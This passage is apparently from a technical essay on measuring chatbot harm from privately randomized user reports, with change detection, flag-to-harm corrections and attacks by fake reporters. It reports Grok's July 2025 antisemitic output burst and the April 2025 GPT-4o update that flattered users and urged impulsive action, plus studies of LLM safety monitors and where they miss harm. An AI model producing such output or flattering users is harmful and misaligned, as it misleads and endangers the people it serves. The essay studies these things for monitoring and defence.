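Erlingsson and colleagues suggest dividing the privacy budget among the reports when values change quickly, as in the last row. This works poorly for harm reports, because matching the precision of one report per person would take about 33 times as many people. Daily estimates are also far less precise when everyone reports every day at ε = 1/30 than when a different thirtieth of the users report each day at ε = 1.

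Tossing new coins for each report does not make a person's true flags, before randomization, independent of one another. Suppose harm affects only 1% of users, in a tenth of their conversations. Thirty true flags from each person would then carry only as much information about the overall rate as eight flags from different people. But with reports at ε = 1, the coin tosses add so much noise that this clustering widens the range by less than 1%.

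### Spending privacy only when the rate changes

If the flag rate stays the same for months, asking everyone to measure it again each week wastes privacy. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, designed a protocol that asks for new measurements only when users' own data suggest that the rate has moved. Applied to harm flags, it would work like this:

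1. The company publishes its current estimate, and each phone remembers its own average flag from the time of the last update.
2. At the end of each period, the phone compares its latest average with the remembered one. If they differ by enough, it votes for an update, through a lottery. Phones that see a large difference vote in every period, and phones that see a smaller one vote only occasionally.
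3. If the number of votes exceeds what the lottery alone would produce, every phone sends a randomized version of its latest average, and the company publishes a new estimate. Otherwise the old one stands.
4. Each phone keeps track of the privacy it has spent. Once it reaches a fixed limit, it sends only random noise.

Phones that detect no change also send random noise, so they use almost none of their privacy budget while the rate is stable. The limit in the last step keeps each person's total privacy loss at or below ε over the whole run, for any data.

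The accuracy guarantee needs more assumptions. Users must belong to groups whose members all have the same flag rate at any given time, and their flags must be independent. Each group must be large. With a million users in ten groups, ε = 1 and a year of weekly periods, the smallest group needs about 27,000 people. The rates must also change rarely. If n is the number of people, T the number of periods and ℓ the number of flags per person in each period, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in every period is at most

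4(⌊log T⌋ + 2) × √(ln(12nT/δ) / (2ℓ))

as long as few enough changes have occurred. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of α requires 1/α² flags per person per period, and the protocol can handle fewer than εα√n changes when there is only one group.

These conditions rule out the protocol for rare harms, though it is better suited to common behavior. For an error of 0.1 percentage points, each person would have to supply about a million flags in each period, which would take 480 years at forty conversations a week. With a million users and ε = 1, the protocol could not reliably follow even one change. If each of those users flags forty conversations every week for a year, the formula gives an error above 10, although a rate can't exceed 1. The error is so large because each phone has to detect the change in its own data, and almost no phone could detect a rise from one harmful conversation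 in a thousand to two.

### Asking once per period, or counting people

For harm reports, the simplest solution is to ask each person once per long period and use fresh randomness each time. A product with 800 million users that asked each of them once a year could collect about 2.2 million reports a day. At ε = 2, that is enough to measure a flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points every three days. Each person's privacy loss still adds up slowly, to a total ε of up to 10 after five annual reports, and the company should tell users both this total and the figure for a single report. The limit should apply to the person, not the device, or someone with a phone and a laptop will report twice as often.

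If a company already has repeated reports, it can average each person's reports over a fixed period and enter that average into the confidence sequence as a single observation. One person's reports can depend on one another in any way, as long as different people's averages are independent. The range then reflects the number of people, a million in the example, rather than the number of reports. Averaging doesn't improve users' privacy, because the company has already received the individual reports.

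The company could also ask whether a user had any "yes" flags in a month, rather than asking about each conversation. The phone would store the month's flags and send only one randomized answer. If a user has 170 conversations a month, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a "yes" flag, the chance of at least one is about 16%. Measuring that monthly rate to within half its value at ε = 2 takes about 450 reports, compared with 6.7 million for the rate per conversation.

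However, an analyst can't convert this quantity into a rate per conversation without knowing how harm is spread among users. It is also more sensitive to careless answers. A user who wrongly taps "yes" after one conversation in a hundred would have at least one "yes" in four months out of five. Counting people instead of reports is enough only if different people's flags are independent, and they were not independent in July 2025, when Grok produced a burst of harmful output.

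## Grok in July 2025, when harmful output came in a burst

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated code behind Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. The update accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs* recounts that Grok began to mirror extremist views in those posts and published antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, and later removed the old code and apologized. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault, but Musk seemed to disagree. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that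 praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behavior through its instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model.

These posts were public, and in a message quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. If a private chatbot failed in the same way, each user would see only their own conversation, and a developer who could not read those conversations would have to rely on something like randomized reports. But most of the calculations so far assume that users' flags are independent, which they are not when a faulty update reaches many users at once.

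### What the range covers when flags depend on one another

Suppose an update has a 1% chance of making every reply harmful and otherwise makes none harmful. Before the release, each conversation has a 1% chance of getting a "yes" flag. Afterwards, either everyone has a "yes" flag or nobody does, so the estimated flag rate will be close to 100% or 0%. Reports on this one update can't show that the chance was 1%, however many people send them.

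The earlier range for a changing rate also holds if the analyst treats the flags as fixed numbers, so that only the coin tosses are random. Waudby-Smith and colleagues state in a corollary that the range then covers the actual share of "yes" flags among the people who reported, which is 0% or 100% in this example. The flags can depend on one another in any way, as long as each phone tosses fresh coins.

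The corollary covers only people who sent reports, but a small change to the proof extends it to everyone. The original proof assumes that flags are independent, but uses this only to show that a gambler who bets against the true rate can't expect to gain from the next report. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same result without independence if the analyst replaces each conversation's flag rate with its rate given everything that happened before. The range then covers the average of these conditional rates. That history can include the release of a faulty update, so conversations during Grok's 16 bad hours would count at their higher rate.

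It can even include the flags from all of a day's conversations, if the app then picks some of those conversations at random. The chance that a picked conversation has a "yes" flag is the share of that day's conversations with a "yes" flag. The range therefore covers the average of these daily shares, weighted by each day's number of reports, however strongly users' flags depend on one another. Strictly, the app would have to be able to pick the same conversation twice, but this hardly matters when it samples a small fraction.

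The developer can therefore measure how much harm users flagged in a given period despite dependence between users, but that dependence becomes a problem if the developer claims that the figure is the model's usual rate and will hold next month.

### How much a shared shock adds to the error

Survey statisticians measure dependence with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of m people in which any two members' flags have correlation ρ, the design effect is

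1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is the same correction that applied to one person's repeated reports, with a group of people in place of the person. It applies to the true flags. In randomized reports, the coin tosses add variance of their own, which is independent from phone to phone. The variance of the estimated flag rate from n reports is therefore

(p(1 − p)/r² + (m − 1)ρ × f(1 − f)) / n

where p is the expected share of "yes" reports. At ε = 1 and a flag rate f of 0.1%, the first term in the brackets is 0.92, while f(1 − f) is only 0.001. Dependence between flags has to be very strong, or extend to very many people, before it matters:

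| Dependence between flags | Design effect for true flags | Variance of the estimate, relative to independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of 100 people, ρ = 0.05 | 5.95 | 1.005 |
| All ten million reporters, ρ = 0.001 | 10,001 | 11.8 |

Groups of 100 could be school classes or online communities whose members use the chatbot in similar ways. Privacy noise hides nearly all of the correlation between their reports, as it does for one person's repeated flags. But a much weaker correlation shared by all ten million reporters makes the variance almost twelve times as large.

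A correlation of 0.001 between users' flags can reflect a substantial change in the model. Suppose the flag rate is 0.067% in nine months out of ten and 0.4% in the tenth, when an update goes wrong. The long-run average is then 0.1%, and the flags of any two people who report in the same month have a correlation of 0.001. If ten million people report in one month at ε = 1, the Hoeffding-type range is about ±0.10 percentage points where it is tuned to be narrowest. In a bad month it would run from roughly 0.3% to 0.5% and miss the long-run rate. A developer who used this 95% range to estimate the long-run rate would be wrong about 10% of the time.

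Collecting more reports in the same month would make this worse. With a billion reports, the range would shrink to about ±0.01 points around that month's rate and would miss the long-run rate in both good and bad months. To estimate the long-run rate, the developer needs data from many months, or from many updates if updates cause the shocks. The Grok incident would then count as one observation, no matter how many users had reported it.

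*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming independent samples when it constructs a confidence sequence for how often a model's answers to a given prompt break a rule. The assumption is reasonable there because the same model generates each sample afresh. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that independence is much harder to justify after deployment, when users adapt to earlier answers and developers change the model. Xie recommends that developers look for changes in the model's behavior over time.

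### How a running average hides a burst

A range for the running average rate stays valid during a burst, but it may not reveal the burst. Suppose a company has received ten million reports at ε = 2 while the flag rate was 0.1%. A range that adapts to the variance would run from about 0.06% to 0.14%. If the limit is 0.15%, the monitor has already cleared the model. Then a faulty update raises the flag rate to 3%, and 100,000 more reports arrive before the company fixes it. The running average is now

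(10,000,000 × 0.1% + 100,000 × 3%) / 10,100,000 = 0.13%

This is still inside the old range. The rate has risen thirtyfold, and the monitor does not raise an alarm.

A new confidence sequence that used only the last 100,000 reports would give a range of about 2.6% to 3.4%. It would typically exclude 0.15% after fewer than 5,000 reports. Grok's faulty update was live for 16 hours, and if the 100,000 reports arrived evenly over that time, the first 5,000 would take less than an hour. The lower bound for the running average would pass 0.15% only after about 320,000 reports at the higher rate, which would take more than two days.

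The company would also have to collect reports quickly. The design described earlier samples each day's conversations after the day has ended. xAI switched Grok off at about 3 p.m. on July 8, so nearly all the reports about the burst would have arrived after it was over. To detect a burst in time, the app would have to ask users about a random share of conversations as each one ends.

In this example, the analyst also has to know when to start the new sequence. If she picks the most alarming stretch of data after seeing it, she loses the 95% guarantee, for the same reason she would lose it by repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval. She needs a method that tests every possible starting time and corrects for testing them all.

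### Starting a new sequence again and again

When the flag rate is constant, an analyst can narrow a confidence sequence by keeping only the values that lie in every range so far. Howard and colleagues advise against this when the rate may change, because the ranges may eventually have no value in common. A single new report could then turn a very precise estimate into an almost useless one. But ranges with no common value are also evidence that the rate has changed.

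*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses this as an alarm. The method starts a new confidence sequence with every observation and keeps updating the earlier ones. It signals a change when no single value is consistent with all of them. If the developer has specified which rates are acceptable, it also signals a change when none of those rates remains possible. Sequences that began around the time of a change contain little data from before it, so they can react quickly. If the new observations are independent, the average delay is at most 3/(1 − α) times the number of observations a new sequence needs to become narrow enough to exclude every acceptable rate.

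The guarantee about false alarms differs from that of a confidence sequence because it concerns the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that this is at least 1/α, even when the observations depend on one another. With α = 5% and a new sequence for each report, the guaranteed average is only 20 reports between false alarms. A company that receives 150,000 reports a day and accepts one false alarm a year would need an α of about one in 55 million.

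The arithmetic is easier to follow if the company starts new sequences once an hour. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe a method that can work this way and stores a single number. In terms of the earlier gamblers, a new gambler arrives at the start of each hour with $1 and bets that the flag rate is above the 0.15% limit. The earlier gamblers keep betting with whatever they have left. Suppose they all bet that the rate has risen to 3%. At ε = 2, each "yes" report multiplies their money by 1.18, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.975. If L is the product of these factors over the hour, the gamblers' total money M becomes

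new M = L × (old M + 1)

The company raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. It sets this threshold at $8,760 so that false alarms are at least one year apart on average, since a year has 8,760 hours.

While the flag rate is within the limit, no gambler can expect to gain. The gamblers bring in $1 per hour in total, so their combined money averages at most $1 per hour elapsed. This also holds if they stop at the moment of the alarm, when they have at least $8,760, so the average time until the alarm must be at least 8,760 hours. By the same reasoning, the chance of a false alarm in the first week (168 hours) is at most 168/8,760, or about 2%.

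In the example where the flag rate jumps to 3%, a gambler who starts at the moment of the change typically reaches $8,760 after about 4,300 reports. At 6,250 reports an hour, the first hourly check would usually raise the alarm. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the rate rose to 0.3% and the gamblers had bet on that rate, a gambler who started at the change would need about 1.5 million reports, or ten days. A developer doesn't know beforehand how large a change will be, but can combine bets on different rates without weakening the guarantee, because Shin and colleagues show that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector.

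### Two kinds of promise about false alarms

A 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector set to one year might raise about ten false alarms in a service that runs for ten years. The better choice depends on what a false alarm leads to. One false alarm a year is tolerable if an engineer spends an afternoon checking recent updates, but may not be if a regulator withdraws the model.

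A developer can also get the stricter promise from an e-detector by giving the gamblers smaller stakes. If the gambler who starts in hour n receives 6/(π²n²) dollars, all the stakes together never exceed $1. An alarm at $20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. The disadvantage is that later gamblers start with very little money, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. This table shows how many reports a gambler who starts at the change would typically need at ε = 2:

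| Promise about false alarms | Flag rate rises to 3% | Flag rate rises to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one year between them on average | 4,300 | 1.5 million |
| At most a 5% chance of ever having one, change after one year | 10,200 | 3.5 million |
| The same, change after ten years | 12,400 | 4.3 million |

The stricter promise delays the alarm by about an hour for a burst as large as the one in the example, so a developer has little reason to avoid it. But for the smaller rise, it increases the delay from ten days to more than three weeks.

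Berrett and Yu (2021), in *Locally private online change point detection*, studied how to detect changes under the stricter promise of local differential privacy, where data is randomized before collection. They believed their work was the first to do this. For ε up to 1, their method's delay in detecting a change in a simple average is proportional to 1/(ε² × jump²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the jump is the size of the change. Halving either ε or the jump therefore makes the delay about four times as long. They also prove that no other locally private method can detect the change much faster.

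After an alarm, engineers need to know when the change began so they can match it to an update. The time of the alarm is a poor guide because every method has some delay. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (Yadav, Cadir and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how precisely a single change can be dated from privately randomized data and presents methods for dating it, including one based on randomized response. These methods need a completed dataset, so they suit the investigation after an alarm. The developer should also restart the confidence sequence from that point. More generally, Xie recommends that old guarantees may need to be suspended after a change and rebuilt for the new conditions.

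### Monitoring experiments with language models in 2026

None of the 2026 experiments described here on monitoring language models used randomized user reports, but several tested the same statistical tools on true labels or scores. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from standard tests. At each step, their monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 that another model had labeled. It used the true labels to estimate and remove the bias in the other model's labels, and computed an anytime-valid lower bound on the running average error.

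From step 200, the researchers gave the model harder questions that it could not answer correctly. The running average error took 80 steps to pass the permitted level, at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. With only the correctly labeled answers, the alarm came at about step 530. Better labeling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration rather than momentary failures, so it would be the wrong quantity to monitor for a burst like Grok's.

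Many companies use another language model, called a judge, to score their product's replies. A falling score can mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old replies that humans have already scored. Because these replies never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method runs one betting test on the new replies and another on the fixed set. If the test on the fixed set raises an alarm before the other test does, or soon afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

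Li tried this with two real changes to a judge. When a different model version replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When the judge received stricter scoring instructions, which made the product look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tested what the paper describes as common industry practice, an ordinary 5% test repeated on a moving window of recent scores. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. In the runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change happened.

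In another of Li's experiments, quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when the judge scored 30% of the replies, but a monitor with a separate test for each topic did. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, found a similar weakness in a method for monitoring models that predict probabilities. The method detected changes about as reliably as the best alternatives, but took substantially longer when a change was local. Separate tests would help with user reports too, but each group would need enough reports of its own.

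A developer that can read the output may be able to stop individual harmful replies without waiting for evidence about the overall rate. During the incident, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a sequential test to the scores that a second model gives each step of an AI agent's work. The test stops runs that are likely to fail, while limiting how often it stops successful ones. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the text.

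*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compared this test with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The simpler rule performed about as well overall and raised alarms earlier. Both depended heavily on the quality of the score. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another using a general safety model.

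Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to a model without any user data. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a method that sends a model a small number of queries before and after a possible change, including a change to its instructions. For Grok, the queries would have had to go to the bot on X. xAI said the fault was in code that ran before the language model, so someone who queried the model directly might have noticed nothing.

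If a developer relies on user reports, the users take the place of Li's judge, and their behavior can change too. After news of a scandal like Grok's, users might flag replies they would have ignored a week earlier, and the flag rate would rise even if the model had not changed. To check for this, the app could sometimes show users a fixed sample reply and ask, under the same lottery, whether it was harmful. A shift in the answers would suggest that the users' judgments had changed. But if users had always failed to recognize some kind of harm, their answers to the fixed sample would stay the same, and so would the flag rate.

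## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when user feedback missed the harm

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

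### An update that test users preferred

During training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in what it called an early assessment, it said it believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

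An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of such a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training put on getting "love" reactions from users. In a live test, the version with the most weight received 28% more of these reactions than the version with none, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much weight could also teach a model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Because users seldom reward a refusal, the signal sometimes penalized justified refusals.

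OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), people in a trial with a small share of users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. It launched the update because the trial users liked the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

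User feedback did help end the episode. Users began complaining about absurd flattery right after the launch, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. But the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of the first warnings about ChatGPT's new behavior had come in March, in emails to OpenAI's leaders from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. Because these people were delighted, a count of thumbs-down ratings would have missed them.

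A monitor could ask whether a reply was harmful instead of whether the user liked it, but evidence suggests that many people would still tap "no" after a harmful reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Some imagined themselves in a written dilemma, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than other participants rated replies that disagreed with them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that participants called both kinds of AI objective equally often. Nobody asked them whether the replies were harmful, but people who mistake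 flattery for objective advice seem unlikely to report it as harmful.

Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that they often regretted. Asking users the question a week later might therefore catch more bad advice, but it would not catch false beliefs that they still hold.

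### Converting the flag rate into a harm rate

Let s be the share of harmful outputs that users flag, and c the share of harmless outputs that they leave unflagged. Flags come from the harmful outputs that users recognize and from the harmless ones that they flag by mistake, so the flag rate is

f = s·h + (1 − c)(1 − h)

Solving for the harm rate gives

h = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If s and c both equal P, it becomes Warner's estimator, with the user's judgment in place of the spinner. Warner chose the odds of his spinner, but nobody knows the odds that a user will recognize harm. A flag rate of 0.15% is consistent with very different harm rates:

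| Harmful outputs flagged (s) | Harmless outputs flagged (1 − c) | Harm rate (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.50% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.51% |
| Any share above 0.15% | 0.15% | 0% |

In the last row, no outputs are harmful, but users flag 0.15% of them by mistake. Deliberate false flags would have the same effect.

In the earlier example with 7 million reports, the monitor cleared the model because the upper bound on the flag rate, 0.149%, was just below the limit of 0.15%. But if users flag only a tenth of harmful outputs and never flag harmless ones, the harm rate could be as high as 1.49%, about ten times the limit.

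Even when the analyst knows s and c exactly, the correction widens the range, because she divides its width by s + c − 1. If users flag half of all harmful outputs and hardly any harmless ones, she needs four times as many reports for the same precision. At ε = 2, measuring a rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 27 million reports instead of 6.7 million.

Under the same formula, the flag rate can also fall while harm rises. Suppose users flag 0.15% of ordinary conversations but only 0.05% of flattering ones, because people who have just been praised rarely complain. If an update raises the share of flattering conversations from 5% to 50%, the flag rate falls from 0.145% to 0.10%, and the update looks like an improvement. The formula's denominator is negative in this case because s is smaller than 1 − c. We don't know whether this happened with GPT-4o, since OpenAI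 has published neither rate, but the preferences of its trial users are what we would expect if it did.

### When most people do not answer

Suppose 10% of the people the app asks respond, and 0.1% of those say "yes", which is 0.01% of everyone asked. If everyone who didn't respond would have said "no", the rate for the whole group is 0.01%. If they would all have said "yes", it is 0.01% + 90% = 90.01%. Without further assumptions, any rate between these two is consistent with the data. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't respond, so asking more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share respond.

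An analyst can narrow the range by making an assumption about the users who didn't respond. If they are at most twice as likely as those who did to have "yes" as their answer, the upper end falls from 90.01% to 0.19%. If they are at most ten times as likely, it falls to 0.91%. The analyst can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

The design described earlier counts silence as a "no", so it would produce the lowest figure, 0.01%. Counting silence this way also lowers s. If 10% of people answer after a harmful conversation and half of them recognize the harm, s is only 5%.

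Because phones send reports even when their users don't answer, the company does not see how many people answered. It could estimate this by having a separate group of phones report, through the same lottery, whether their users had answered. At ε = 2, about 10,000 such reports would be enough to estimate a response rate of 10% to within one percentage point, if the company checked only once.

Chatbot users rarely give unprompted feedback. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. Users repeated their question more than 10,000 times in the same sessions, so dissatisfied users usually just try again. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a love reaction, according to Han and colleagues. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers rated at least one reply in about 2% of their conversations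 with a coding assistant. Positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because people tended to leave once they had what they wanted.

People who have agreed to take part in a study respond far more often. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that participants who tried an AI agent for analyzing genetic data submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. An app that asks one short question would probably get a response rate between these extremes. A company could recruit a panel of volunteers to raise the rate, but volunteers may use the chatbot differently from everyone else.

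The people who do respond are not typical either. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe a deployed system that appeared to satisfy users 34% of the time based on raw ratings and 83% of the time after correction. These figures come from an earlier publication about their own method. They then simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The uncorrected average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Correction methods that made only weak assumptions about who responds were still off by 22 to 33 points, because different combinations of quality and response rates produce the same feedback.

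Their best method added two assumptions, about how often users give thumbs-up ratings and by how much thumbs-down ratings outnumber them, and its error was 4 to 13 percentage points. That may be good enough to judge whether most users are satisfied, but an error of 4 points is forty times a harm rate of 0.1%.

### Having experts read a sample

The most direct way to estimate s and c is to ask some users for permission to read their conversations. Experts decide which conversations were harmful, and the analyst compares the experts' decisions with the users' flags.

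Suppose experts read 15,000 randomly chosen conversations from people who consented. They judge 15 to be harmful, of which users had flagged 7. Users had also flagged 8 of the 14,985 harmless ones. The 95% range for s runs from 21% to 73%, because it rests on only 15 cases. The range for 1 − c runs from 0.023% to 0.105%. To carry this uncertainty into the harm rate, the analyst combines the least favorable ends of the ranges. With the earlier range for f, the highest possible harm rate is

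(0.149% − 0.023%) / (21% − 0.023%) ≈ 0.6%

The lowest is zero, since mistaken flags could account for the entire flag rate. Each of the three ranges has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined range has up to a 15% chance of being wrong. Limiting that combined chance to 5% would make the combined range even wider.

But the experts' sample also gives the harm rate directly. Fifteen harmful conversations out of 15,000 give a 95% range of about 0.06% to 0.16%, much narrower than the range from 7 million randomized reports. If the people who consented are typical, the company doesn't need the reports to find the harm rate at that moment. The reports are useful for tracking the harm rate between expert reviews and for covering people who would never let anyone read their conversations, though those people may also differ in how often they encounter harm and how well they recognize it.

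Reading 15,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 1,250 hours. Second opinions would add to that, but they matter because, as described earlier, clinicians often disagreed about the same responses. If experts wrongly judged one in a thousand harmless conversations to be harmful, they would measure a true harm rate of 0.1% as about 0.2%.

Experts could instead read only flagged conversations, which would take less time. The app could ask a user who taps "yes" for permission to send the conversation to an expert. If the flag rate is 0.2% and experts find that half of the flagged conversations were harmful, the harm rate is at least 0.1%, however much harm users missed. This can support an alarm, but it can't show that a model is safe, because it doesn't measure unflagged harm. It also assumes that flagged conversations are equally likely to be harmful whether or not the user agrees to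 share them. And anyone who shares a conversation reveals that they flagged it, so the lottery no longer protects them.

### Letting a classifier on the phone set the flag

A small AI model on the phone could check each sampled conversation for harm and set the flag itself. The phone would then run the lottery and send a report as before. This removes the problem of users staying silent, and the developer can estimate s and c in advance by testing the small model on conversations that experts have labeled.

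Such a classifier may be as lenient as the users it replaces. Hong and colleagues had 26 language models predict whether users had liked or disliked each of 2,000 real exchanges, split evenly between the two. All 26 leaned towards predicting that the user was satisfied. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1% of the liked responses but only 61.5% of the disliked ones.

These figures can serve as example values for c and s. With a true harm rate of 0.1%, a classifier with these values would flag about 11% of conversations, and more than 99% of the flags would be false. Even if the developer knew s and c exactly, measuring the harm rate to within 0.05 percentage points at ε = 2 would take about 40 million reports. If the developer assumed c was 89.1% but it was actually 89.0%, the estimated harm rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

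A classifier built for a specific harm should raise fewer false alarms than one that predicts whether a user will dislike a reply. Sharma and colleagues built one to find conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, for instance because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. It rated 0.076% of a random sample of 1.5 million conversations as severe. The sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points, but the error from misclassification could be far larger. On a scale from none to severe, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That level of agreement doesn't rule out that the classifier wrongly rated 0.04% of the conversations that weren't severe as severe, in which case more than half of its severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

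They used large models on a company's servers. A phone would have to run a much smaller model, which would probably make more mistakes. A company could instead run a large classifier in protected hardware that its staff can't look into. In either case, someone other than the developer should test the classifier, because a developer that has overlooked a kind of harm in its chatbot may well overlook it in the classifier too.

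### Reporting only changes in the flag rate

If a developer can't estimate s and c, it can report how the flag rate changes instead of treating its level as a measure of harm. If s and c stay the same between two periods, the two rates are related by

change in f = (s + c − 1) × change in h

The factor s + c − 1 can't exceed 1. So if users flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, a rise of 0.15 percentage points in the flag rate means the harm rate rose by at least 0.15 points. The developer can conclude this without knowing s or c.

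However, the harm rate can grow by a different factor than the flag rate. Suppose users always flag 0.10% of harmless outputs and the flag rate doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%. The part of the flag rate above 0.10% has grown from 0.05 to 0.20 percentage points, so the harm rate has quadrupled.

This all depends on s and c staying constant, and an update can change them. If an update doubles the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% but the new harm is subtler, so that s falls from 50% to 25%, the flag rate hardly changes. The fixed sample reply suggested earlier would not reveal this, because it would not contain the new kind of harm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, showed a similar blind spot using data on about 590,000 financial transactions, where it can take months to learn which ones were fraudulent. A monitor that used only immediately available information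 caught every simulated change that affected the transactions' observable features, but it never detected a change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

A company can also lower s through how it chooses updates. If it tries several versions and releases the one with the lowest flag rate, it favors versions that do little harm, but also versions whose harm users don't notice. Randomized reports do not prevent this, because the company needs only each version's totals to compare them. To avoid it, the company would have to choose updates by other tests and use the flag rate only for monitoring.

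Comparisons can also miss harm that was already present in the baseline version. If OpenAI had measured changes from the late-March version of GPT-4o, going back to it would have returned the measured change to zero, even though that version still flattered users. A developer that relies on changes should therefore have experts read a new sample after each major update, which requires another round of consent requests and more expert time.

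## Attacks by fake or dishonest reporters on locally private counts

Someone who wants a chatbot withdrawn or kept in service might try to distort the count, unlike the users described so far, who may misjudge a reply, tap carelessly or stay silent. Randomized response makes this easier because the correction for the coin tosses magnifies the effect of false reports, just as it magnified the errors of people who ignored Warner's spinner.

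*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that every locally private system that collects a single message from each person has this weakness. In the paper's threat model, n people send reports and an attacker controls m of them, but the company doesn't know which ones. These m reporters can coordinate and send anything they like, while everyone else runs the lottery honestly.

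### One false reporter in a thousand

Let γ be the share of false reporters, m/n. An honest phone sends "yes" with probability (1 − r)/2 + rf, but a false reporter can send "yes" every time. The analyst subtracts (1 − r)/2 from the average report and divides by r, as before. If all the false reporters send "yes", the average estimate is

f + γ × ((1 + r)/(2r) − f)

If they all send "no", it is

f − γ × ((1 − r)/(2r) + f)

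At ε = 1, the two fractions are 1.58 and 0.58. This table shows the effect when the true flag rate is 0.1% and one reporter in a thousand is false:

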